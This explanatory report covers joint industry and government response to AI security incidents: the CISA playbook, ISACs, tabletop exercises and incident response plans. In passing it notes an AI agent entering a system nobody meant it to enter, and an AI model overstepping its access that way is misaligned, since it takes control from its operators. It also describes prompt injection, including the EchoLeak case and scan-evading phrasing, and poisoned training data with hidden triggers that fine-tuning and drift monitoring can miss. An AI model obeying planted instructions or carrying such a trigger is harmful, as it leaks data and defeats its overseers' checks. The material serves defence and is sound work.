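# Joint response to AI security incidents: collaboration playbooks and the groups in which industry and government share information

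## AI security incidents, the January 2025 playbook and the people it addresses

In an AI security incident, someone breaks into, tampers with or disables an AI system, or uses one to attack other people's computers. Few organisations can deal with such an incident alone, because a typical AI service combines data, software and machines that belong to different companies. In a joint response, those companies and the government share what they know and warn others at risk. The US government's guidance on joint response is the AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, which the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners published on 14 January 2025.

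An incident from August 2025 shows how the facts can be spread across several organizations. Thieves obtained the digital tokens that gave Drift, an AI chat agent sold by the software company Salesloft, access to its customers' Salesforce databases. For about ten days they used the tokens to copy data from hundreds of companies, then searched it for passwords and cloud keys. Only Salesloft could work out how the tokens had leaked, and it traced the leak back several months to its account on the code-hosting site GitHub. Salesforce had the records of the thieves' queries. Each customer knew which secrets its own staff had typed into support tickets, and Google's threat analysts, who were comparing several victims, linked the thefts to a single group.

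The thieves needed only the tokens, so they had no reason to touch the AI model behind Drift. When an attacker does reach a model, its *developer*, the company that built it, is indispensable because nobody else knows what went into the model or how it behaved before. The *provider*, which offers the model to others as a service or product, holds the logs of who sent which request. The *adopter*, which uses the model in its own work, sees the damage, such as a wrong payment or a leaked file. A government may recognise the attacker from other cases or from intelligence it cannot publish. One company can fill several of these roles (Google builds models, sells access to them and uses them in-house), but a hospital that buys an AI service usually has only the adopter's view. Jen Easterly, who directed CISA when the playbook appeared, told Axios (2025) that there was "no single entity that has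 all the information".

### The AI pipeline and what can go wrong in it

The AI pipeline is the chain of data, code libraries, training runs, model files, connected tools and hosting that companies use to make an AI service. Whoever maintains the part that an attacker reached tends to know the most about the attack.

| Part of the pipeline | Who usually knows most about it | What an attacker could do there |
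|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer and its data suppliers | Plant false examples that teach the model a hidden fault |
| Code libraries | The volunteers or firms that maintain them | Slip malicious code into an update |
| Training runs | The developer | Steal an unfinished model or alter its settings |
| Model files | The developer and the sites that distribute the files | Swap a clean file for a doctored one |
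| Connected tools | The adopter and the tools' makers | Use the AI system's access to reach mail or databases |
| Hosting | The provider or its cloud company | Read other customers' requests, or shut the service down |

Security specialists sort the resulting harm by the property that the attacker damaged. *Confidentiality* means that only people entitled to information can read it. An attacker breaches it by copying a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, or by getting a chatbot to reveal another customer's documents. *Integrity* means that systems and data stay as their owners intended. A gang violates it by planting false examples in a bank's training data so that the fraud detector lets the gang's payments through. An attacker can also violate it by hiding instructions in a web page to redirect an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions in software.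 *Availability* means that the system works when people need it. An attacker damages it by taking down a hospital's transcription service with a flood of junk requests.

Integrity is probably the hardest of these for an adopter to judge alone. An outage is easy to notice, but a model with poisoned training data may still answer nearly every question correctly, and an adopter that catches an occasional mistake cannot easily tell sabotage from the errors such models make anyway. In its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025), CISA advises partners to share information "early and often" because AI systems are complex and their security problems are difficult to trace to a root cause. Early reports are more likely to be wrong, so CISA asks those who report to state how confident they are and whether they have confirmed malicious activity or only suspect it.

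### CISA, JCDC and the industry sharing centres

CISA is the civilian agency that protects federal networks and helps the owners of power grids, waterworks and other critical infrastructure protect theirs. In the defence authorisation act for 2021, Congress provided for a joint cyber planning office within CISA. In August 2021 the agency launched the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), its standing group of companies, US agencies and foreign governments. The first company members included Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, the network carriers AT&T, Lumen and Verizon, and the security firms CrowdStrike, FireEye Mandiant and Palo Alto Networks, according to PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*. These companies see much of other people's traffic, which makes them useful when an attack spreads. The Defense Department, US Cyber Command, the FBI and the National Security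 Agency (NSA) also joined, and the group first worked on ransomware and incidents at cloud providers, according to Defense Daily's *New CISA Collaborative Center Bonding, Easterly Says*.

JCDC's members plan for future threats, analyse ongoing attacks and publish defensive guidance. Cybersecurity Dive credits the group with coordinating the government's real-time response to major incidents and producing detailed risk assessments for whole infrastructure sectors. JCDC has no power to compel anyone. CISA's *JCDC FAQs* describes membership as voluntary and directs questions of national policy to other bodies. It also says that joining neither helps nor hurts a company bidding for federal contracts. JCDC.AI, the part of the group that deals with threats to AI systems, ran two rehearsals of AI incidents in 2024 and then led the work on the playbook.

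Many industries also have an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC), which collects reports of threats from companies in one field, such as water, finance or health care, and shares them with its members. The government hosts JCDC, whereas an ISAC belongs to its members. Visner (2026), testifying to a House subcommittee on behalf of the Space ISAC, described a centre that its industry and academic members lead and mostly pay for, and that has written agreements with several US agencies and with authorities abroad. A bank that runs a poisoned fraud model could therefore warn other banks through its ISAC without going to the government. The model's developer might never hear of it that way, since it is not a bank.

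The proposed AI-ISAC, part of the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan, is meant to fill that kind of gap. Cybersecurity Dive noted that it would be the first ISAC built around a technology instead of a sector. According to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026), it was still in development in February 2026, when Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said the government did not want to duplicate what private groups already had.

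Whichever channel a company uses, it needs some control over where its information goes next. The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) is a set of labels for this purpose, which the sender puts on a message or document:

- **TLP:RED** restricts the information to the individual people who receive it.
- **TLP:AMBER** lets recipients pass it on, where there is a need to know, inside their own organisation and to its clients. The stricter form, TLP:AMBER+STRICT, leaves out the clients.
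- **TLP:GREEN** allows circulation within the wider security community, though not publication.
- **TLP:CLEAR** sets no limit.

A provider that has caught someone stealing model files might mark the victim's name red and the thief's internet addresses green, so that other companies can search their own logs for those addresses. In the fact sheet, CISA commits to respecting the label when it shares information with companies, other levels of US government and foreign partners. The system relies on trust, since a label is not a security classification or a contract. A member that ignores one mainly risks receiving less information in the future.

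### Who wrote the playbook, and for what

CISA produced the playbook with the FBI, the NSA's AI Security Center, the Australian and British national cyber agencies and 21 companies. Axios reported that the contributors included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, so several of the largest developers and providers helped write rules that they could later choose whether to follow. CISA said in its launch press release that about 150 specialists from government, industry and foreign partners had shaped the text through the two 2024 exercises. Participants told Axios that the project depended on three and a half years of building trust, roughly as long as JCDC had existed.

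The fact sheet sets out four aims:

- to help US agencies, companies, foreign partners and others work together, so that they understand the risks better and AI systems become more resilient
- to guide JCDC partners in voluntarily sharing information about incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems
- to set out the channels for sharing and the protections that go with them, which come mainly from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Sharing Act)
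- to explain what CISA does with the information it receives

The playbook's intended readers include AI developers, providers and adopters. Axios reported that it was written for security analysts, incident responders and other technical staff in those organisations. The procedures are designed mainly for JCDC's partners, but anyone may send a report to the same email address, and CISA says it welcomes incomplete reports. CISA also encourages operators of critical infrastructure outside JCDC to use the playbook's categories in their own information-sharing arrangements.

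The playbook is voluntary and does not override existing legal duties, so a company that must report a breach under another law still has to do so. A developer that discovers its model has been stolen and does not report it has not violated the playbook.

The JCDC playbook guides the exchange of information between organisations. It is not a manual for repairing a damaged AI system. In a company's security team, a playbook is usually a technical procedure for a particular kind of attack, with steps such as disconnecting a machine, cancelling keys or restoring from a backup. Under the JCDC playbook's reporting checklist, partners should tell CISA which remedy they applied, for example whether they rolled a model back to an earlier version. The company's own response plan still has to cover what to switch off, how to tell which earlier version is clean, and what to do if none is.

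### What counts as an AI cybersecurity incident

The playbook defines an AI cybersecurity incident as an event that, without lawful authority, endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, of systems it enables or creates, or of their data. This wording follows the general definition of an incident in US federal law but replaces information systems with AI systems.

The word *endangers* means that an event can be an incident before it causes any damage. For example, a developer has an incident if it catches an intruder just before they reach its model files.

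The phrase *without lawful authority* excludes police acting under a warrant and testers a company hires to attack its own model. It is harder to apply when an AI agent with a legitimate task enters a system that nobody meant it to enter, because there may be no human intruder whose authority can be judged.

An event needs to harm only one of confidentiality, integrity or availability to qualify as an AI security incident. If a model invents a legal precedent unprompted, that error alone does not qualify, because nobody has tampered with the model, read its confidential data or shut it down.

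The definition covers more than the model because it includes *systems it enables or creates*. A customer portal that runs on a chatbot is a system the AI enables, and a program that a coding agent writes and installs is a system it creates.

*Their data* covers what those systems store. The Drift theft qualifies at least on this ground, because the stolen tokens were the chat agent's own credentials.

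On a strict reading, the playbook does not cover attacks that use a working AI model against conventional software. Suppose a criminal uses a commercial model to find a flaw in a water utility's control software and breaks in. The model works as its developer built it, and the utility's controls are neither AI nor the product of AI. The utility can still report the attack to CISA as a normal cyber incident, but the developer, whose logs may hold the most telling evidence, is not dealing with an AI cybersecurity incident as the playbook defines it. By 2026 this use of AI to find flaws had become a main concern of US officials. In July the White House announced a group through which AI developers and operators of essential services would share information on flaws that advanced models find, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*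 (2026).

CISA also explicitly excludes AI safety from the playbook's scope, along with fairness and ethics. The fact sheet describes AI safety questions as risks to human life, health, property or the environment, and CISA tells organisations to act promptly on such dangers under their own procedures. CISA gives no reason for either exclusion in the fact sheet.

The line between security and safety is hard to apply because one event can involve both. If an attacker alters a model that suggests drug doses, the tampering is a breach of integrity and belongs in a report to JCDC. The danger to patients falls under the hospital's own emergency procedure and perhaps the remit of a health regulator. The same staff may have to run both processes within the same hour, and the playbook includes no way to combine them.

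### After the change of administration

The playbook came out six days before Donald Trump's second inauguration. Easterly was about to leave, and Republican leaders in the Senate had called for abolishing CISA, as Axios reported that day. Alex Levinson, head of security at Scale AI, said that his firm would keep sharing information with its JCDC partners even if the programme ended.

CISA called the playbook "a living document" in its press release and promised regular updates, but the January 2025 edition appears to be the only one. It is also unclear whether JCDC.AI still works as a distinct unit. Cybersecurity Dive's account of staffing troubles at its parent group, JCDC, in July 2025 does not mention it. JCDC had few federal employees and relied on contractors for much of its daily work, including writing memos and arranging meetings. When a contract with the firm ICF lapsed that month,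 the number of contractors fell from more than 100 to ten. CISA's 2027 budget request would cut about $29 million more from JCDC and a sister programme, which the agency expects to recover through cheaper contracts, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

Lisa Einstein, CISA's chief AI officer when the playbook appeared, left during 2025, and the agency had not replaced her by May 2026. That month, Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) put CISA's loss of staff since the start of 2025 at roughly a third. CISA had also missed the first round of government access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. It received full access in June, though the White House had not yet set clear terms for its use, according to DiMolfetta's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). The acting director had told employees that the agency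 planned to hire more than 300 people for essential posts. In the Axios report, an industry source said that the cuts had made it harder for partners to know whom at CISA they should share threat intelligence with. That may be the report's most damaging remark for a scheme that depends on companies volunteering what they know.

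## Rehearsing an AI incident: the tabletop exercises

Partners who do not know whom to contact at CISA can find out before an incident by rehearsing one. They usually do this in a tabletop exercise, where participants talk through their response to an invented incident as it unfolds, without touching a working system. The Center for Internet Security (CIS, 2025) describes such exercises as a low-risk way for state and local governments to find gaps in their plans and improve coordination.

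### How a tabletop exercise works

The organisers write a scenario and divide it into stages, often called modules. At the start of each module a facilitator announces new facts, known as injects. Participants then say what they would do, whom they would tell and what they would need to learn from others. Afterwards the group reviews where it got stuck, and the organisers may write up the problems in an after-action report.

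Suppose a bank learns in the first module that its fraud model has let several large payments through. In the second, the facilitator adds that the model's developer has found an altered file. The bank must decide whether to switch the model off, which would delay thousands of legitimate payments. The developer must decide whether to warn its other customers before it knows how many have the same file. If each side assumes the other will call CISA, the participants have found a gap in their plans.

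CISA offers ready-made packages for organisations that want to run their own exercise. Its template for technology companies, the *Situation Manual* (2025), has two modules, extra discussion questions and case studies. CIS notes that small governments often lack the staff and money to write good scenarios. It suggests drafting them with generative AI, though the user still has to supply detailed data and instructions.

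### The two JCDC exercises of 2024

JCDC held its first AI exercise on 13 June 2024 at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. CISA called it the federal government's first exercise with the private sector on responding to AI security incidents. It lasted four hours and involved more than 50 specialists. Participating companies included Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, OpenAI and Palantir, along with several firms that sell security for AI systems. The FBI, the NSA and the Defense and Justice Departments also took part, and cyber agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand observed, according to CyberScoop's *CISA leads first tabletop exercise for AI cybersecurity*.

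Scale AI hosted the second exercise in San Francisco in September 2024. This time the fictional incident hit the financial services sector, according to Axios' *Feds debut new plan for reporting AI security threats* (2025). Scale AI counted more than 90 participants from government, finance and technology. The change of setting brought in AI adopters, who had been scarce in Reston, and let CISA test a draft of the playbook with companies that run AI in critical infrastructure.

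CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* gives four objectives for the two events:

- to explore opportunities for sharing information about cyber incidents that involve an AI-enabled system
- to examine how companies respond to an AI incident with several stages
- to find weaknesses in the response plans, information sharing and resilience of industry and government
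- to assess what US agencies, companies and foreign partners can share, what they need and what they would put first

Three of the four concern information sharing, and none sets a standard that a participant could fail to meet, such as a time limit for warning other companies.

CISA published the scenario document from the first exercise, which has three modules. In *AI Preparedness/Resilience*, WaterISAC, the water industry's information-sharing centre, encouraged its members to reuse it. A vice president of Palo Alto Networks said in CISA's press release that the exercise would simulate the compromise of a critical AI system. Clayton Romans, JCDC's associate director, told Axios that it dealt with "threats we are seeing now" and with how government and companies can share information about them (*Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, 2024). Scale AI's account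 of the second exercise lists the kinds of organisation that attended but doesn't describe the scenario.

### What the exercises changed in the playbook

CISA says the exercises played a large part in developing the playbook but has given few specifics. It says roughly 150 specialists "shaped" the text. That number is close to the combined attendance of the two exercises, so it seems to count everyone who attended, whether or not their comments changed anything. Cisco, which took part in both exercises, wrote that the second made the playbook practical and actionable but gave no example of a passage that changed.

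Romans offered two more concrete results. He told Axios that the first exercise helped CISA work out whom to contact at each company when an AI incident happens, and helped the companies work out whom to contact in the government. Those contacts are useful, but a public playbook would hardly list them, so readers cannot confirm his claim from its text. He also told CyberScoop that AI companies new to JCDC needed a shared vocabulary with its older partners.

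CISA probably had the outline of the playbook's definition of an incident before that work on vocabulary. On the day of the first exercise, Romans described an incident as a danger either to an AI system or to another system that an AI had created. The published definition covers both cases, so the idea cannot have come from the second exercise, though that exercise may have refined the wording.

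In June 2024 CISA was planning an "AI Security Incident Collaboration Playbook". The version it published in January 2025 dropped the word *incident* from the title and covered newly found vulnerabilities as well as incidents. Participants may have asked for the wider scope, since companies often find a flaw before anyone exploits it, but no public record links the change to either exercise.

An after-action report would settle such questions, but CISA does not appear to have published one for either event. It has done so for other exercises. *Cyber Storm IX* (2024), its after-action report on one of a series of national cyber exercises held every two years, covers the planning, the scenario and the main findings. Keeping a review private can make sense, because companies speak more freely about their weaknesses when competitors and attackers will not read about them, but it also means that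 a hospital or bank outside JCDC cannot learn from the mistakes made in Reston and San Francisco.

### A published scenario, stage by stage

The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI held an exercise in Paris on 11 February 2025, alongside an international AI summit, and published a review of it. About 200 people of 20 nationalities took part, from more than 70 companies, according to ANSSI's *AI & Cyber* (2025). The organisers mixed AI specialists, security staff and crisis managers in each room, with two facilitators, one an expert in crisis management and the other in AI security. ANSSI later released the scenario, the players' guide and the facilitators' notes in English so that other organisations could run the exercise.

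The fictional incident begins at a company that supplies AI models to other businesses. A state-backed group has broken in with a phishing email, moved through the supplier's network and poisoned the training data of a video surveillance model. The players do not know this. They first see an unrelated attack on another of the supplier's products, an open-source model for office work.

| Stage | What happens | What the players must work out |
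|---|---|---|
| A public flaw | Researchers publish a vulnerability in the office model, and the French government's response team issues an alert | How they would notice someone exploiting it, and whom they would tell inside the company |
| A data theft | Criminals feed the AI assistant malicious instructions and extract secrets from a finance firm, Novatrade Capital | Which data the assistant could reach, and how to trace the theft in old records |
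| Publication | The stolen data appear online | Which authorities to notify, and what to tell staff, customers and the press |
| A false alarm | An image shown to the cameras triggers the poisoned model, which behaves erratically until the airport evacuates | How to isolate the surveillance system, and what to do about outside suppliers connected to it |

The decisions in the table follow the questions that ANSSI gave its facilitators. The design is clever because the finance firm and the airport have no reason to talk to each other. Only the supplier serves both, and it might attribute the airport's trouble to the public flaw, when a different attacker caused it by a different route. Sharing information early would help, but it could also mislead the airport, which would look in the wrong place if the supplier told everyone that the office model was the cause.

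ANSSI's after-action report lists eight problems that participants raised, several of which directly affect joint response. Companies still know and share little about vulnerabilities in AI models. Some systems log so little of their behaviour that investigators may be unable to find what went wrong. Suppliers and customers also need to settle which of them is responsible for the model, the data and the decisions made with it, especially when the system behaves oddly.

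Participants recommended that companies include the people who run their AI systems in the crisis team and brief press officers on the technology early. They also wanted public security alerts that data scientists can understand and act on. This small change could help a lot, because the person able to replace a faulty model may not read security bulletins.

ANSSI presents all this as a summary of discussions, which binds neither the participants nor the organisers. The summary does not record how long each group took to reach a decision or how many groups missed the second attacker. ANSSI set up the exercise because it already believed that AI and security specialists cooperate too little, so the finding that they should talk more was close to an assumption it started with.

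### Exercises for ministers and commanders

Other organisers have rehearsed the decisions that fall to political leaders. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had funded and publicly supported FlowGPT's developer. Halfway through, the organisers introduced a competing model that was just as capable, had few safeguards and was free for anyone to download. The government could put pressure on FlowGPT's developer, but that would not stop criminals from using copies of the competing model that were already in circulation.

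The officials had not agreed beforehand when a wave of attacks becomes a national crisis, and they spent time debating what they were facing when they should have been responding. They also could not independently judge the model and relied on what its developer chose to tell them. Shamir and colleagues list agreed thresholds and a structured flow of information from developers among the priorities that came out of the sessions. The case for thresholds is persuasive because the officials actually lost time. The exercises give weaker support for the information flow, because the organisers had invented the developer and decided how much it would reveal.

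The attacks in those sessions would probably not count as AI cybersecurity incidents under the JCDC playbook's definition unless they hit AI systems, because FlowGPT was working as built. The same is true of the scenario that FS-ISAC, the financial industry's information-sharing centre, announced for October 2024, in which deepfakes and trading algorithms destroy public confidence in banks. Organisers outside JCDC seem to worry at least as much about attacks that use AI as about attacks on AI systems.

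*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated meeting of the US National Security Council's principals about a cyberattack by AI agents. Participants wanted fast analysis of AI and cyber evidence, sturdier infrastructure and a detailed response plan in place before such a crisis. The US Army held a half-day exercise with executives from companies including Google, OpenAI and CrowdStrike, according to DVIDS's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*. In the scenario, an adversary uses AI to launch constantly changing attacks on Army networks during a crisis in the Indo-Pacific.

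Participants in a 2026 NATO exercise, some in Poland and others joining from their home countries, struggled to synchronise their responses across time zones. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, reported an observer's complaint that government ministries often "work beside each other but not with each other".

Most of these events test one level of an organisation at a time, so the minister who must approve a public warning doesn't rehearse with the engineer who knows whether it is right. Cyber Europe 2026, a general exercise built around attacks on transport, required coordination at technical, operational and political levels together, according to Digital Watch's *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises*. An AI incident would be a good subject for a similar exercise.

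### What a rehearsal can and cannot show

Tabletop exercises are good at exposing missing contacts and unclear authority. If nobody in the room can say who at the developer is allowed to withdraw a model, the exercise has found a real gap. Other examples are the European officials' lack of a threshold and the poor coordination between NATO ministries.

Tabletop exercises are a poor measure of how quickly people would respond to a real incident. At the Reston exercise, the people who would need to find one another were already in the same building, on a weekday, with four hours set aside. A real incident might start on a Sunday night, when the only engineer who understands the model is on a plane. Participants can say "we would check the logs" in a few seconds, but checking them may take days, or be impossible if the provider has deleted them. Exercises with remote participants are more realistic,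 and an unannounced call to the contact list would be more realistic still.

An exercise also cannot show whether a company will disclose a real breach, because admitting to an invented theft does not upset customers, lower the share price or attract a lawsuit. The companies at the JCDC exercises had volunteered, so they were probably more willing to talk than most. Their enthusiastic statements in CISA's press release are weak evidence of anything beyond that willingness, particularly when they come from firms that sell AI security products.

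The benefits also fade. By Romans' account, the clearest gain from the first exercise was knowing whom to contact, but staff cuts at CISA have since left some partners unsure whom to call. A company using a contact list from 2024 may now send an urgent warning to someone who has left. JCDC would need to repeat its exercises, or at least keep testing the list, to preserve this benefit.

### What to prepare before an incident

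The exercises point to four preparations that a company can make cheaply in advance and would find hard to improvise:

- Named contacts at the developer, the provider, the main customers, the relevant ISAC and CISA. Each needs a deputy and a number that someone answers at night. At an AI company the list should include a person who understands the model as well as a security officer, and somebody should call every number a few times a year.
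- Agreed labels for the information that the company expects to share. Staff can decide in advance which TLP colour each kind of information normally gets. Otherwise a cautious employee may mark everything red, and the people who could use the warning will never see it.
- Legal clearance for the first message. Lawyers can review a template, check which customer contracts restrict disclosure and name the person who may approve a report out of hours. The company can then send a short, incomplete warning while the lawyers study the rest.
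- A backup channel that does not depend on the company's normal systems. In the French scenario the attackers extracted secrets through an office assistant, a product that can search documents and summarise email. Staff who discussed the break-in by email might be briefing the thieves. A separate messaging service with accounts already set up would do, provided that it does not run on the AI supplier or cloud company under attack, and so would a printed list of telephone numbers.

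## What a response plan must cover when a model or AI pipeline fails

Good contacts and a pre-approved message help a company alert others to an incident, but the JCDC playbook leaves repairing the AI system to each company's own response plan.

Three guides from 2025 can help a company write a response plan. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), published by the US standards institute NIST as SP 800-61 revision 3, gives general advice on cyber incidents. The *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, covers generative AI. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) from the Coalition for Secure AI, a project of the standards consortium OASIS Open, also focuses on AI.

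### Why a model is harder to repair than ordinary software

Engineers fix an ordinary software failure by repeating the input that caused it, then finding and correcting the faulty code. They confirm the repair by checking that the same input now gives the right result. Microsoft points out that this method fails with AI, because the same prompt may produce a harmful answer one time and a different answer the next.

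This variation makes a clean test less reassuring. If a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of runs, the chance that *n* independent runs all look fine is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If a fault appears in 1% of runs, a hundred-run test has about a 37% chance of missing it. It takes about 300 runs to cut that chance to 5%, and even then the testers must already know which input triggers the fault.

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the prompt, any documents it has retrieved and the conversation so far, so a failure may not come from a faulty line of code. Microsoft warns that investigators may narrow down the contributing factors without isolating a single defect.

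When the fault lies in the model's weights, the developer may have to retrain the model. For a large model this can take weeks or months, and it may not work. Training from scratch on the same data brings the fault back if the planted examples are still there. Fine-tuning, which is extra training on clean examples, is quicker but can leave the fault in place. For example, if the model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a secret phrase, and the clean examples never include that phrase, fine-tuning doesn't train the model to respond to it correctly.

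### The steps of a response

Security monitoring normally covers logins, network traffic and files, so it can miss a failure that shows only in a model's answers. OWASP recommends monitoring how the model responds to a fixed set of test inputs. It also suggests statistical measures such as the population stability index, which compares recent outputs with those from a period when the model worked well. For each type of output, analysts take the recent share *a* and the earlier share *b*, calculate (*a* − *b*) × ln(*a*/*b*), and add up the results. If a model's approvals rise from 70% to 78% of its decisions, the index is about 0.03, which many analysts would ignore because it is below 0.1. A change can also have a harmless cause, such as the provider updating the model.

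Once staff suspect a failure, they need to establish when it began, which model versions it affects and who used them. For an agent, they also need to know which data and tools it could reach, and whether it used them as expected. In June, Microsoft (2026) published a playbook for answering these questions about its own Copilot and Azure AI products. Microsoft notes that a gap in a safety filter can let through thousands of harmful outputs before a person reviews the first one.

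Preserving evidence can conflict with stopping the damage. The Coalition for Secure AI wants forensic copies made before containment, while OWASP says containment should be immediate. A response team can satisfy both by first removing the system's ability to act, which deletes nothing, then copying its state, and only then clearing anything. One of the coalition's containment measures for a chatbot with memory is to purge its conversation history, which might erase the instruction that caused the incident if the team hasn't copied it first.

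Containment usually means cutting the AI system off from whatever it can damage. Microsoft's *Create AI Incident Response Playbooks in Sentinel* gives the examples of revoking an agent's credentials and quarantining the endpoint, the address through which other software reaches a model. Shutting the system down can also do harm, so the plan needs a fallback, such as an older model or staff who can handle urgent cases by hand.

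The plan must also say who may shut the system down. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, argues that an AI feature is not ready for use unless the on-call engineer can disable it alone at 3 a.m. In the coalition's sample table of duties, an AI engineer takes the model offline, an incident commander is accountable for the decision, and the legal team has a right to be consulted. LeadDev's rule seems better for a system that is actively leaking data. The legal team can agree in advance on the conditions for an emergency shutdown.

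Removing the cause may take minutes or months. Staff can delete a planted document quickly, but they must then rebuild the search index that contains it. They must replace faulty weights with an earlier version or a newly trained one. If investigators could not isolate a single cause, staff may have to address several possible causes at once.

Before restoring service, the team should repeat the attack many times on an isolated copy and try variations of it. It should also run some ordinary tasks there to check that the repair has not broken anything else. The coalition recommends bringing functions back in phases, with closer monitoring than usual.

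The coalition suggests holding the final review meeting within one to two weeks of resolving the incident. Nelson and colleagues advise sharing many lessons as soon as responders identify them, because recovery now often takes weeks or months. Their advice suits joint response better, since other users of the same model remain exposed in the meantime. The review should also cover the model's earlier outputs, because repairing the model does not correct the payments, code or medical notes that people have already accepted from it.

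### The evidence to keep

Because nobody can count on making a model repeat an answer, investigators depend on what the system recorded at the time. They need:

- the exact version of the model and of its system prompt, the standing instructions that it receives before a user's request, along with settings such as the level of randomness
- the prompt and the raw output, with the time, the user or machine account, and a session number that links entries in different systems
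- every tool call, including the tool, the details sent to it, the target and whether the system allowed the action
- the documents that the model retrieved, saved as text because a web page may have changed since
- data provenance, meaning where each batch of training or reference data came from, when it arrived, who altered it and which model versions used it
- fingerprints of model files, datasets and code libraries

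A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code calculated from a file's contents. Any change to the file produces a different code, so investigators can check a suspect file by comparing its code with that of a trusted original.

Prompts often contain personal data or trade secrets, so many companies keep few of them or delete them soon. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man suggests storing either a redacted prompt or a hashed copy with the time, user and model. Redacted text is more useful because a hash cannot reveal an unknown malicious instruction. A hash can only confirm that somebody sent a text investigators already have, and moving one comma produces a different hash. For high-risk systems, a company could keep encrypted originals that only a few people can open.

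### Four kinds of failure

The table gives a starting plan for four common failures. Legal duties to notify regulators or customers are additional and vary by country and industry.

| | Hidden instructions | Poisoned data | Stolen files or keys | Compromised library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First signs | Tool calls or links that the user did not ask for | Odd answers about one name, phrase or type of case | Large downloads, a jump in queries, or a key in use from an unfamiliar place | Unexpected network traffic, or a file with the wrong fingerprint |
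| Records needed | Prompts, outputs, retrieved text and tool calls | Data provenance, training dates, and decisions by model version | Storage and key-use logs, and a list of who could open the files | Packages, versions and installation dates on every machine |
| Quickest safe containment | Disable the agent's tools and quarantine the source | Freeze the data and return to an earlier model or human review | Revoke the keys and block downloads | Isolate affected machines and stop new installations |
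| Test before restart | Replay the attack and variations with dummy tools | Compare cases with and without the suspected trigger | Confirm that old keys fail and files match trusted fingerprints | Rebuild from clean packages and check their fingerprints |
| Whom to tell outside | The provider, the owner of the infected page, and people whose data leaked | The data supplier, the developer, and every adopter of the affected versions | The cloud host, the police, and owners of data that the key opened | The library's maintainers, the package site, and users of anything built with it |

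### Instructions hidden in what the AI reads

An AI model cannot reliably distinguish its user's instructions from other text it reads. Researchers at Aim Security exploited this in EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an employee a specially written email. When Copilot processed the email, it could leak company data through a link, even if the employee clicked nothing. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and no customers suffered a breach, according to OWASP.

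The right containment depends on how the malicious instruction got in. In the Coalition for Secure AI's sample procedure, staff suspend the user's session if the instruction came from the user. If it came from a retrieved document, they filter or remove the document, and if it is in the agent's own configuration, they take the agent offline. This is sensible because blocking one user would not stop the agent from reading the same infected web page for the next user.

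However, the procedure begins with a scan for known attack templates, which could miss an attack with new wording. OWASP describes attackers who split an instruction across several messages, encode it or switch languages halfway through. The test before restart should include such variations. The coalition also suggests containing an incident by making a simple chatbot's answers less random. That might help with erratic output, but the model may then just follow the planted instruction more consistently.

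A company may not know which AI tool read the instruction. The worked scenario in Microsoft's March playbook on prompt abuse (2026) centers on an unapproved AI tool. In such a case, the security team may have no logs to search, and its first job is to find out which tools employees use.

### Poisoned training or reference data

Reference data are documents that a model looks up while answering. If an attacker plants a false one, staff can delete it, rebuild the index and check the answers that drew on it. Poisoned training data are harder to fix because the model has already learned from them, and deleting them does not change its weights.

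OWASP lists several research tools for detecting hidden triggers but recommends them only for highly advanced security teams. One of them, Neural Cleanse, tries to reconstruct the pattern that flips a model's decision. Researchers designed it and several of the others for image classifiers, so a company should not assume they will work on a large language model.

A hypothetical case shows how the response might go. A firm trains a model to screen car insurance claims and sells it as a service to several insurers, so the firm is both developer and provider. Criminals slip false examples into a batch of training data. Each one names the same garage and is labelled "honest", so the model learns to clear claims that mention that garage.

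| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Version 14 enters service |
| 3 March | A data supplier delivers 40,000 labelled claims, including 400 planted ones |
| 16 March | Version 15, trained partly on that batch, replaces version 14 |
| 13 April | Version 16, trained on the same batch and some later data, replaces version 15 |
| 5 May | A claims adjuster spots the same dented door in nine photographs, and the firm withdraws version 16 that evening |

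The model screens 6,000 claims a day. Version 15 was in service for 28 days and version 16 for 23, so the faulty versions screened 306,000 claims. All of those claims were exposed, but far fewer were affected. The insurers find 220 claims that name the garage, of which the model cleared 213. It normally clears about 60%, which would be 132 of the 220, so the planted data probably let through about 81 extra claims.

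Those extra approvals raised the model's overall approval rate by less than 0.03 percentage points. The population stability index would have been about 0.0000003, far too small to set off an alarm. Drift monitoring can catch a broad change in behaviour but is nearly useless against a trigger this rare.

The firm deletes prompts after 30 days, so on 5 May its logs go back only to 5 April, and the records of 120,000 exposed claims are gone. The insurers keep their claim files for years and can still search them for the garage, but nobody can find the earlier victims if the firm withholds the garage's name to avoid embarrassment.

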